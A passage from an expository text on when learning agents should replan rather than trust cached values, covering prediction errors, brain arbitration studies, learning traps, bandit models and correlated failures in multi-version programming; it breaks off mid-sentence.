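The bracketed term in the Q-learning rule is a reward prediction error. If a chest that always held 10 turns out to be empty, the error on opening it is −10. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* uses much the same formula whether the outcome is a reward or pain. Brains appear to compute something similar. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* (Lee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons carry this error.

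A state prediction error measures how unlikely the agent's model made the state it has just reached:

SPE = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the lid being locked, finding it locked produces an error of 0.01 and finding it unlocked produces an error of 0.99. The error doesn't depend on reward, so a rat exploring an empty maze can still be surprised in this way.

Response conflict arises when two incompatible responses are active at once, as when the word "red" is printed in green ink in the Stroop task. Botvinick and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, measure it by a quantity that grows with the product of the two activations. Activations of 0.5 and 0.5 give a product of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. In their model, conflict on one trial makes the person use more control on the next. They propose that the anterior cingulate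 cortex, a region in the front of the brain, detects the conflict. Conflict isn't strictly surprise, because it doesn't compare an outcome with a prediction, but it has the advantage of appearing before the person responds.

People may also learn to expect conflict. *An insula-frontostriatal network mediates flexible cognitive control* (Jiang, 2015) models people as predicting the conflict on each trial, then updating the prediction based on whether the trial contained conflict and how long they took to respond. This prediction is close to a cached deliberation estimate.

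The agent already computes the two prediction errors in order to learn. It uses the reward error to update its cached values and the state error to update its model, so using them to trigger planning adds only a comparison with a threshold. Like a stored estimate, this trigger avoids the regress. But an agent that only caches values has no model, so it has no state prediction error. A network whose connections stay fixed after training may compute neither error unless someone adds the calculation.

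### Setting the threshold

Suppose an agent plans whenever its reward error is larger than a threshold in either direction. Rewards vary even when nothing has changed, so a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses real changes. For example, the error might normally vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2, and in one episode out of 100 a change might shift it down by 6. The agent loses 0.2 each time it plans needlessly, and each time it misses a change it loses whatever it would have gained by correcting the cached value.

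| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Average loss if a miss costs 5 | Average loss if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 2% | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 0.017 | 0.168 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 50% | 0.026 | 0.501 |

The best of these thresholds is 4 when the penalty for a miss is 5, and 2 when the penalty is 100. The agent can't infer this penalty from the error. Either a designer has to build it in or the agent has to learn it. If the agent learns it, the agent is again relying on a stored estimate.

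Averaging several errors improves the trade-off but delays the response. Averaging over four episodes reduces the standard deviation to 1, and a threshold of 3 gives about 0.3% false alarms and 0.1% misses once all four episodes come from after the change. Until then, the average includes errors from before the change.

### Keeping a record of both systems' errors

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, propose that the brain judges its model-based and model-free systems by their recent prediction errors. In their task, a player chooses left or right at two stages and ends up with a red, yellow or blue coin. In some rounds only one colour, announced at the start, earns money. Values cached when a different colour paid are then misleading, so planning helps. In other rounds every colour pays, and caching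 works well. The transition probabilities also vary, with a choice leading to its two possible next states either 90% and 10% of the time or equally often.

The arbitrator in the model judges the planner by its state prediction errors and the cache by the average size of its reward prediction errors. A system is reliable if its recent errors have been small. The probability P of relying on the planner then changes according to

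dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

where α is the rate of switching from the cache to the planner, and β is the rate of switching back. Each rate falls as the system currently in control becomes more reliable:

α = A / (1 + exp(B × reliability of the cache))

The formula for β has the same form but uses the planner's reliability. A and B are constants that the researchers fit to each person's choices. If the reliabilities stay the same, P settles at α/(α + β).

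Suppose A is 1 and B is 5 for both rates. If the cache's reliability is 0.9 and the planner's is 0.5, P settles at about 13%. If a run of unexpected rewards then lowers the cache's reliability to 0.3, P climbs to about 71%. The climb is gradual because P depends on a record of errors, not just the latest one.

The researchers scanned people's brains while they played. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* names two areas that seem to weigh how reliable the two systems are: the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the front of the brain, and the frontopolar cortex, at the very front. Their connection with the posterior putamen, an area involved in habits, changed according to which system was more reliable, but the researchers found no such change in the connections with areas involved in planning. O'Doherty suggests, as a possibility for later work to test, that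 habit may be the default and that the arbitrator brings in planning by holding habit back.

The reliability signal has held up fairly well. Heo, Sung and Lee (2021), in *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, found it in the same two areas when they scanned 28 people doing this task. Scans show only that activity correlates with reliability, but *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* provides causal evidence. In that study, a weak current through the scalp over the left side of the prefrontal area shifted the balance between planning and caching, with excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifting it in opposite directions.

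It is less clear that the brain keeps the two systems' errors separate. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that a signal in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain, reflected both cached predictions and the planner's predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. They had expected it to reflect only cached predictions. If an arbitrator used this signal to estimate how reliable the cache is, the estimate would also depend partly on the planner's predictions.

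### When the task gets harder

Prediction errors measure how well each system has been predicting, but not how much work planning takes. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) therefore used a similar task but varied the number of options at the second stage between two and four. They randomly changed the money paid for each colour of token on every trial to keep planning useful. The researchers scanned 22 of the 24 participants.

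Kim and colleagues compared 117 versions of the arbitration model. In the version that fitted best, having more options made people switch from the cache to the planner more readily, though the researchers had expected people to plan less. People fell back on cached values only when there were more options and the transitions were also random. The researchers interpret this to mean that people plan harder as a task becomes more complex, until it exceeds what their planning can handle.

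The evidence for this combined effect is weaker than the evidence that randomness reduces planning. Kim and colleagues estimated how much people planned by fitting the model to their choices. In those estimates, the interaction between complexity and randomness had a p-value of 0.039, compared with less than 0.0001 for each factor alone. They also point out that when there are more options, people get less practice with each one. People may therefore have planned more partly because their cached values were worse.

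A more basic problem is that the model runs the planner on every trial, so relying on the cache saves no computation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that in everyday life the planner eventually stops running, but they saw no sign of that in the task, where conditions changed every three to seven trials.

### Noise or change?

In these models, reward prediction errors make the cache look unreliable and so increase planning, while state prediction errors make the planner look unreliable and reduce it. Planning less after state errors makes sense if the transitions are random, because even a good plan will often lead to the wrong place. It makes less sense if a door has just shut for good, because one observation can correct the agent's model, while its cached values stay out of date.

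Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that an agent needs to tell apart when deciding whether to plan again. Expected uncertainty is unreliability the agent already knows about, such as that of a cue it has found to be right only 60% of the time. Unexpected uncertainty arises when observations are so unlikely, even allowing for that unreliability, that the situation has probably changed. Three failures in a row have a probability of 6.4% if the cue is right 60% of the time, but only 0.1% if it is right 90% of the time. An agent that expects more unreliability should therefore require stronger evidence before concluding that something has changed. Yu and Dayan propose that the brain signals expected uncertainty with the chemical acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with norepinephrine.

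In the small-loss maze, the agent expects an open chest in one episode out of 100, so a single payoff of 5 instead of 9 is no reason to change anything. Two or more such payoffs in ten episodes are stronger evidence that the rate has changed. They would happen about 0.4% of the time at the old rate, but 26% of the time if chests were now open in one episode out of ten, a rate at which planning is worthwhile. An agent that compared each error with a fixed threshold would either respond to both cases or ignore both.

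Mistaking noise for change, or change for noise, could lead an arbitrator to rely too much on habits. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, gave the coin task to 30 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 30 without it. The patients relied more on cached values, and in the fitted model this came from greater uncertainty in their planners' predictions. Patients with weaker connections between the prefrontal area and the putamen tended to have more severe compulsions (correlation −0.57). These results fit the idea that an arbitrator can rely too little on a planner, but they don't establish that this causes compulsions.

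A preference for one strategy doesn't necessarily come from faulty arbitration either. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reports on monkeys that chose either by what an object looked like or by where it was. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on location and responded faster. The paper suggests that these monkeys may have defaulted to the less effortful strategy, and says that this bias doesn't necessarily mean their arbitration was impaired.

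Recent work suggests that people also learn from experience how much to plan in a given task. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, trained people on a two-stage task in which the starting state tended either to alternate or to repeat. Alternation makes planning more useful, as in Kool and colleagues' task with two starting states. People whose starting state had alternated more during training planned more in a later test. They must have carried something over from training, but it could have been a stored estimate of how useful planning is or a running record of the cache's errors.

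### Checking the reasons for a plan

Early planning robots faced a similar problem. Most changes around a robot are irrelevant to its current plan, so replanning after every change would waste time. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a robot that stored each plan in a table showing the conditions that the remaining steps depended on. The robot checked only those conditions and continued if they held. It could skip ahead if chance had made some steps unnecessary, and it had to replan if no part of the plan would still work.

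This can detect a failure before it happens. A robot carrying a key to a chest could notice a blocked corridor before it reached the end and missed its reward. But a plan can keep working while a better one becomes available. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) therefore also monitors facts that made the planner reject an alternative. In the maze, a planner rejects going straight to the chest because the lid is locked. If it records that reason and can easily check the lid, it can reconsider when the lid is open, even though fetching the key would still work.

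A cached value comes with no such list of reasons, so an agent that has stored only the 9 doesn't know that the lid is worth checking. A designer could store the conditions alongside the value, but someone would have to work them out first, and the agent would have to spend some effort checking them in every episode.

Control engineers use a numerical version of the same idea. A standard digital controller recalculates its command at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. Tabuada (2007), in *Event-Triggered Real-Time Scheduling of Stabilizing Control Tasks*, studies a controller that waits until the error e, the gap between the last state it used and the current one, becomes large compared with the current state x:

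|e| > σ|x|

Here x is the system's distance from its target. With σ at 0.1, a machine 50 centimetres from its target recalculates after drifting 5 centimetres, and one 10 centimetres away recalculates after drifting 1 centimetre. Controllers that plan several steps ahead can similarly keep an old plan until the measured state differs too much from the predicted one.

Tabuada proves that a small enough σ guarantees stability for suitable systems. This guarantee is much stronger than any available for the brain models, but it holds only if the designer knows how the system behaves and its state is measured continuously. It also ensures only that the system will approach its target, which may no longer be the best one.

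### The visible loss and the hidden loss

In the key-and-chest maze, an agent that doesn't plan fetches the key every time, and its cached value for doing so is close to 9. When the chest is open, the agent's reward prediction error depends on the version of the maze.

| Version | Payoff from fetching the key | Reward prediction error | Loss from not planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 5 | about −4 | 5 |
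| Visible large loss | −20 | about −29 | 30 |
| Hidden large loss | 9 | 0 | 30 |

With a threshold of 10, the agent plans only after the visible loss. With a threshold of 3, it also plans after the small loss, where planning isn't worthwhile on average. No threshold above zero makes it plan after the hidden loss, because the key brings exactly what the agent expected.

Even when the agent can see the loss, surprise triggers planning only after the loss has happened. The next chest is still locked with a probability of 99%, so planning then will probably reveal nothing. An agent that planned only in the episode after a surprise would gain about 0.001 per episode on average, compared with 0.10 for an agent that always planned. Surprise helps much more if changes persist. If the chest after an open one were open half the time, planning in the next episode would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.2 = 14.8.

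The agent could also respond to its first visible loss by planning in every episode from then on, which is the better policy in this version. It would still have lost 30 by then. The first loss comes after 100 episodes on average, and an agent that planned in all of them would have lost only 20 to planning. If the harm destroyed the agent, it would have no later episodes in which to plan. An earlier warning, such as seeing the harmful thing from a distance, could prompt the agent to plan again in time, but only if its model made the sight surprising or it had stored the right condition to check.

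A reward-based trigger also requires the agent to observe its reward. If a repair fails months after a robot has left, the robot won't have an error to respond to unless somebody reports the failure. A state prediction error can be available sooner, but it doesn't measure how much the agent has lost. Suppose the agent in the hidden version could notice, when it returned with the key, that the lid was already open. Its state prediction error would be 0.99, but it would still receive 9 and would have to work out how much it could have received by going straight to the chest.

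Response conflict doesn't help with the hidden loss either. The cached values are 9 for fetching the key and about 0 for going straight, so only one response is strongly active. The agent could discover the 39 by occasionally going straight at random. If it did this in one episode out of 20, it would find an open chest about once in 2,000 episodes. In that time it would give up 9 on each of about 99 trips to a locked chest, or 891 in total, and gain 30 once.

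## Can a wrong estimate of the value of thinking correct itself?

In the hidden large-loss maze, neither uncertainty nor surprise prompts the agent to plan. The agent still has a learned estimate of what planning is worth. If that estimate is wrong, experience might correct it, depending on whether it is too high or too low.

The agent with a single estimate V plans only when V is positive. Suppose the chest is always locked, so planning is worth −0.2, but V starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent makes 18 plans that change nothing before V falls below zero and it stops, losing 3.6 in total. Now suppose planning is worth 0.10 but V is −0.2. The agent doesn't plan, so it never compares a planned action with the one it would have taken anyway, and V stays at −0.2. It loses 0.10 per episode on average, or 1,000 over 10,000 episodes.

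Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes a general pattern in which learners that pursue options they rate positively and avoid options they rate negatively correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell also finds a bias in learners that choose a low-rated option less often without giving it up.

### Fifty locked chests

An agent can end up with a low estimate even if it didn't start with one. Suppose the agent in the hidden large-loss version plans in each of its first 50 episodes, and after that plans only if the average result so far is positive. The probability that all 50 chests are locked is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. In that case every plan was worth −0.2, so the average is −0.2 and the agent stops planning. It then receives 9 in every episode, whatever planning is worth, so it never learns that the true average value of planning is 0.10.

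An agent that finds one open chest among the first 50 has an average of 30/50 − 0.2 = 0.40 and keeps planning. But there is a 37% chance that the next 100 chests are all locked, in which case the average falls to zero and this agent stops too.

The odds are poor because planning usually loses a little and occasionally gains a lot, so a small sample often contains only losses. The 50 results are also identical, so an agent that judged its uncertainty by how much they varied would conclude that it had none.

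### Even the best policy can stay wrong

Economists and statisticians study this problem with bandit models, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs and learns only about the one they play. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the idea to a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never find out. Experimenting loses money now and brings its benefit later, when profits count for less. After enough bad luck with the better price, another trial is no longer worth the expected loss. An agent can therefore keep a wrong estimate permanently even if it learned correctly.

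Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example in which learning stops completely. The seller knows that one of two theories of demand is true. At price p, the probability of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first theory and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 if the first is true and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is one half under both theories, so the seller learns nothing from whether the customer buys. A seller who gives the second theory a probability of two thirds, and tries to earn as much as possible from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Their beliefs don't change, so they keep charging 1 and lose about 8% of the profit they could have made if the first theory is true, or 6% if the second is.

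In the hidden large-loss maze, not planning is like charging 1. Fetching the key brings 9 whether planning is worth −0.2 or 0.10.

Harrison and colleagues found two modified policies that solve the seller's problem. The expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the truth, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. Both policies avoid prices at which the two theories make nearly the same prediction. But the seller can identify those prices only because the problem supplies both theories in advance. An agent that has never encountered an open chest may have no second theory to test.

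### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of bias the hot stove effect, after the cat that gets burned once and then avoids cold stoves as well. People and organisations often seem to dislike risk and novelty. Denrell and March show that they can avoid both without disliking either, because learners repeat what has succeeded and drop options that at first look worse than they are. Risky options, such as planning in the maze, are especially likely to look bad at first.

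Denrell and March also find that slower learning reduces the bias but makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad. Both effects appear in the maze. With V starting at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent has a 17% chance of meeting an open chest before it gives up on planning. With a learning rate of 0.01, it makes at least 179 plans before giving up, and the chance rises to 83%. But if the chest is never open, the slow learner loses 35.8 before it stops, ten times as much as the fast learner. To choose between the two learning rates, the agent would need some idea of how likely open chests are.

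### Learning traps in people

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term "learning trap" for a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. An earlier paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), studied one such trap by having 101 people play a beekeeper deciding which hives to harvest. The cartoon bees varied in four ways, such as having two or six legs and a striped or spotted body, which gave 16 kinds. Bees were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two of these features. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, harvesting from dangerous ones lost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. Half the combinations of features that people tended to avoid were safe. One group learned nothing about the bees they avoided, while the other group always learned whether the bees were friendly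 or dangerous.

In a test after 64 trials, the group that always got feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the group that got feedback only when it harvested. The second group also more closely followed a rule based on a single feature, such as avoiding every bee with six legs. The two groups' average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few people in the first group harvested from almost every hive.

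In a simulation, a model that received feedback only when it approached a bee developed the same bias. It developed no bias when it received the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. So the bias arose because the model's own choices determined what it could learn, not because it had too little information.

The trap appeared again in Rich and Gureckis's 2018 experiments. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that only about 20% of people in those experiments learned the full rule and about 45% settled on a single feature. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports the same trap in a study of 215 people, where 39.1% of those in the matching condition ended with a one-feature rule. Ostrowski and colleagues repeated the first of the 2018 experiments and found a somewhat smaller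 effect, 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.60.

The payoffs explain why trapped people have little reason to experiment. In the 2018 version, harvesting from a friendly bee earned 1 point and harvesting from a dangerous one lost 3. Someone who follows a one-feature rule avoids eight of the 16 kinds, four of them friendly and four dangerous. Harvesting from all eight would lose an average of 1 point per bee, so avoiding them looks right to a person who can't tell them apart. The one-feature rule earns 8 points per round of 16 bees, while the full rule earns 12. Like the agent that stores one value for all episodes, this person has a correct average for a group they should split.

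Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that most bees were dangerous. People were then far more likely to learn the full rule. Li and colleagues attribute this to losses attracting attention, but the asymmetry could produce the same result. With the payoffs reversed, a one-feature rule leads people to approach too many bees, and they learn from the stings that the rule is wrong.

In Budiono and colleagues' second experiment, 19 people who were using a one-feature rule went through another 64 learning trials on their own, and none of them found the full rule. A third of those who watched the choices of a partner using the full rule did find it, even though they never saw the partner's results.

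These experiments are good evidence that missing feedback can trap people, but they tested decisions about acting in the world, such as whether to approach a bee, rather than decisions about whether to plan. The single-estimate agent is also closer to the original hot stove effect, which concerns one uncertain option. Rich and Gureckis say this simpler effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

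People may be more likely to stop exploring when things are going well. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two identical options, after early experience had made one look better. When 25% of choices were rewarded, people sampled both options fairly evenly and lost the false impression, but when 75% were rewarded, they settled on one option too early and stayed with it. The agent in the hidden large-loss maze receives 9 every time, so it too has few poor outcomes to prompt more exploration.

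### Planning at random

The simplest remedy is to plan occasionally even when V is negative. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one open chest, the agent needs about 300 plans:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The penalties for these plans total 300 × 0.2 = 60. In the hidden large-loss version, the plans gain more than this on average, because each has a net value of 0.10. If the chest is never open, the agent loses all 60, and it doesn't know beforehand which maze it is in.

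Random planning still loses much less than going straight to the chest at random, which loses 891 for every open chest the agent finds. With random planning, the agent loses 20 in penalties and gains 30 for every open chest.

However, finding one open chest may not correct the estimate. If the agent gains 30 once in 300 plans, its average gain per plan is 30/300 − 0.2 = −0.10, so it would still conclude that planning isn't worthwhile. It needs to find at least three open chests in those 300 plans for a positive average, and the chance of that is 58%. To have a 95% chance of a positive average, it needs roughly 2,500 plans, with total penalties of 500.

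The agent must also decide how often to check. If it plans in 5% of episodes, 300 plans take about 6,000 episodes, and it gives up 570 on average by not planning in the other 5,700. If it plans in half of them, 300 plans take only 600 episodes, and it gives up 30. But in a maze where the chest is never open, checking half the time loses 0.10 per episode forever, while checking 5% of the time loses 0.01. The best rate depends on how common open chests are and how much they hold, which the agent is checking to find out. If chests were open once in 1,000 episodes, the agent would need about 3,000 plans to have the same chance of finding one open.

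### Sampling from uncertain estimates

An agent could instead check more often when it is less certain, as the Learned Value of Control model does by drawing its weights at random from a distribution. But that distribution needs an initial width, which the agent can't get from 50 identical results.

Suppose the agent knows that an open chest would bring a gain of 30 and has to learn only how often chests are open. It can represent its initial belief as a number of imagined chests, one of them open. After each new chest, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule. To decide whether to plan, it draws a possible rate from its current belief and plans if that rate is above 1 in 150, the break-even rate. The table shows three agents after they have seen the same 50 locked chests.

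| Initial belief | Average estimate of V after 50 locked chests | Chance of planning next time |
|---|---|---|
| As if 1 of 2 chests had been open | 0.38 | 71% |
| As if 1 of 100 had been open | 0.00 | 37% |
| As if 1 of 1,000 had been open | −0.17 | 0.1% |

The first agent will almost certainly find an open chest soon, while the third will hardly ever look. They have the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from their prior beliefs. An agent also needs a prior belief about the size of the gain. If it assumed that an open chest would bring only 5, as in the small-loss version, the break-even rate would be 1 in 25, and even the first agent would plan only about 12% of the time.

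### Planning when time is cheap

An agent gives up less reward by planning when it has nothing else to do. It could store its past episodes and, while idle, work out what it should have done in each. This is a form of replay, in which an agent learns again from stored or simulated experience. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the early 1990s, used a learned model in this way to improve cached values between actions. An agent could also record how often, and by how much, the offline plan differed from what it did, and use these records to update V.

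Replay can correct a wrong estimate because it gives the agent evidence about planning from episodes in which it didn't plan. Random feedback removed the bias in Rich and Gureckis's simulation in a similar way. If each offline plan has a penalty of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the total penalty is 6 for 300 plans and 50 for 2,500.

Replay works only if the stored episode contains the information a plan would have used. If the agent in the maze stored only "fetched the key, received 9", every episode would look the same on replay. The agent would have to save observations it had not yet interpreted, such as a camera image of the lid, which takes memory.

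The agent also has to choose which episodes to replay. If it picks them at random, it finds open chests no more often than it did the first time, and if all its stored chests were locked, it will never find an open one. Some designs save effort by replaying surprising episodes first. That would help with the visible loss, but episodes with the hidden loss cause no prediction error, so the agent would replay them last. Someone again has to decide how many unsurprising episodes are worth checking.

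### Accepting a loss in order to learn

Some animals give up reward early on in a way that helps them learn. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023) trained 26 rats to tell apart two kinds of object shown on a screen. A rat licked a port in the middle to see an object, then the left or right port to answer. It received water for a correct answer and had to wait after a wrong one.

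A rat that can't yet tell the objects apart will be right about half the time however long it looks, so it would get the most water per minute by guessing quickly. But the rats responded slowly at first and sped up as they improved. At the start, one representative rat gave up over 20% of the reward it could have been earning, and the average across all 26 rats followed the same trend. By the end of training, about 15 of the 26 were earning more than 99% of the reward possible at their level of skill.

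Masís and colleagues explain this with a model that adjusts how it weighs visual information after each error. Looking longer gives the model more information to learn from, so its accuracy improves sooner and its total reward over training can be higher. They also tested the model's predictions and found that the rats' response times depended on how much the rats stood to learn.

A slow start is worthwhile only if the task lasts long enough. Suppose a rat that guesses earns 10 units of reward per session and never improves, while a slower rat earns 8 per session for ten sessions and 16 after that. The slower rat is ahead in total from the 14th session onwards, but if training stops after 12, guessing would have earned more. The rats in the experiment could not have known in advance how fast they would improve or when training would end, so they must have relied on some expectation or built-in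 tendency. They also had an advantage over the agent in the maze, because they could see their accuracy rise as they practised.

Children also accept losses that adults avoid. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave four- to seven-year-olds and adults a task like the one with the bees, using blocks that either activated a machine and earned a reward or incurred a loss. Both groups expected a block to incur a loss if it resembled an earlier one that had. The children were more willing to try it anyway, and they learned the true rule better. Each group learned like the other when it saw the kind of evidence the other had produced, which suggests that the adults had difficulty because of what they chose to try, not how they reasoned about the results. But because the children explored more, they collected rewards less efficiently than the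 adults.

### Where the rate comes from

In principle, an agent could calculate the best amount of checking instead of relying on a fixed rate. Godara, Aléman and Yu (2024), in *Metareasoning in uncertain environments*, develop a theory for agents that must learn about the world while deciding how much to think. The agent's state includes its beliefs about the world and how far it has planned. It can act, which may teach it something about the world, or take a fixed penalty to extend its plan by one step.

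The theory still starts from a prior. When Godara and colleagues apply it to bandits, they assume that the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. Their calculation is also harder than the original decision problem, and the number of possible partial plans grows so fast that they have to approximate the solution. They leave open what does the optimising, and mention evolution, development and the agent itself as possibilities. If the agent does it, this calculation also uses the agent's computation, and the agent can find out whether the calculation is worthwhile only by sometimes doing it.

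## Why do the two kinds of error coincide in rarely visited states?

A wrong cached value does no harm if the agent plans well before acting on it, and skipping a plan does no harm if the cached value is right. An unchecked error needs both failures at once, so its probability is

P(unchecked error) = P(cached value is wrong) × P(nothing triggers planning, given that it is wrong)

"Wrong" here means wrong enough to make the agent choose a worse action. A designer could easily overlook the last condition in the formula by testing a trigger on errors planted in randomly chosen visits and counting how many it misses. This test will make the trigger look better than it is if the agent's real errors occur mostly in situations where the trigger works badly.

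### An example with two kinds of state

Suppose an agent makes 99% of its visits to common states and 1% to rare ones. The error rates in this example are invented to show how much the condition can matter.

| | Share of visits | Cached value wrong | Trigger misses the error | Unchecked errors, as a share of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common states | 99% | 1% | 10% | 0.099% |
| Rare states | 1% | 40% | 80% | 0.320% |
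| All states | 100% | 1.39% | 10.7% | 0.419% |

The designer who planted errors at random would find that the trigger misses 10.7% of them. Since the cached value is wrong in 1.39% of visits, the designer would predict unchecked errors in 0.15% of visits (10.7% of 1.39%). The true figure is 0.42%, nearly three times as high, and about three quarters of these errors occur in the 1% of visits that are to rare states.

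The trigger misses 30% of the agent's actual errors. The prediction is too low because 29% of the wrong cached values are in rarely visited states, where the trigger misses most errors.

### The missing term

Let q(s) be the share of visits to state s, w(s) the chance that the cached value is wrong there, and m(s) the chance that the trigger misses the error. Averaging over all visits gives

P(unchecked error) = Σ q(s) w(s) m(s)

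Write w̄ and m̄ for the averages of w and m over all visits. Each w(s) is w̄ plus a deviation, and each m(s) is m̄ plus a deviation. When we multiply them out, the terms with only one deviation average to zero, which leaves

P(unchecked error) = w̄ m̄ + Σ q(s) (w(s) − w̄)(m(s) − m̄)

The sum on the right is the covariance of w and m. It is positive if the trigger tends to miss more errors in the states where cached values are more often wrong. In the example it is 0.27%, the difference between 0.42% and 0.15%. It is zero if either rate is the same in every state.

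Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, applied the same reasoning to a problem in software engineering. To make critical programs such as flight control more reliable, engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the computer use the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong.

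Eckhardt and Lee define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programs at random, the probability that both fail on the same input is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E averages over inputs, and Var is the variance. Since a variance can't be negative, two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If we pick the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% that independence predicts.

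The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the hardest inputs cause up to 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. It follows from their figures that two programs fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. Engineers would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate of the majority below one in a billion, rather than the five they would need if failures were independent.

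The teams in this model never communicate, but that does not make their programs fail independently. Likewise, training a trigger separately from the cached values does not make the two sets of errors independent if the same states are hard for both.

These are averages over many possible programs or, for agents, over many training runs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may happen never to fail on the same input. Similarly, a particular agent could happen never to make both kinds of error in the same state.

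### What happened when people wrote the programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

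Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, they would have done so on about 126 (a figure derived from the paper's test statistic). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the students gave very similar answers. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones.

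The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say that some supporters of the method misrepresented the experiment. The two had rejected independence only for this one small program, and had said explicitly that voting might still be useful.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students and got a similar result. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most faulty programs made the same mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing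 them. Of the 210 possible pairs of faulty programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this drop came from outvoting one very bad program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

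### Why cached values and triggers fail together

Programs written separately share only a problem. An agent's cached values and the trigger that should catch their errors often share much more.

The agent may learn both an action's cached value and its cached estimate of the value of planning from the same few visits. Suppose an action in some state is worth 10, its cached value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 visits the cached value is 9.95, but after three it is only 2.7. Suppose also that planning in this state helps on one visit in five. After 50 visits the agent will almost certainly have seen planning help, but after three there is a 51% chance that it has not, in which case an estimate of the value of planning based on those visits will be too low. If the agent then stops planning, it stops getting the evidence that could correct the estimate.

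When an agent has little experience of a state, its estimates there mainly stay close to their initial values. If its estimate of the value of deliberation starts high, it will therefore plan in unfamiliar states. The number of visits matters more than their share of the total, because a state that accounts for 1% of a million visits still provides 10,000 examples.

More visits don't help if the agent's features don't distinguish the rare state from a common one. In the small-loss maze, the agent uses the same description whether the chest is locked or open, so its stored averages for fetching the key and for planning are both nearly right when the chest is locked and both badly wrong when it is open.

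Even if the features do distinguish the two, the agent may generalise too much from common cases. Suppose it fills in its estimates for a rare state by adding 20 imaginary visits that went the way common ones do, with fetching the key worth 9 and planning worth −0.2. On three real visits to the rare state, fetching was worth 5 and planning was worth 1. The agent's estimates are then

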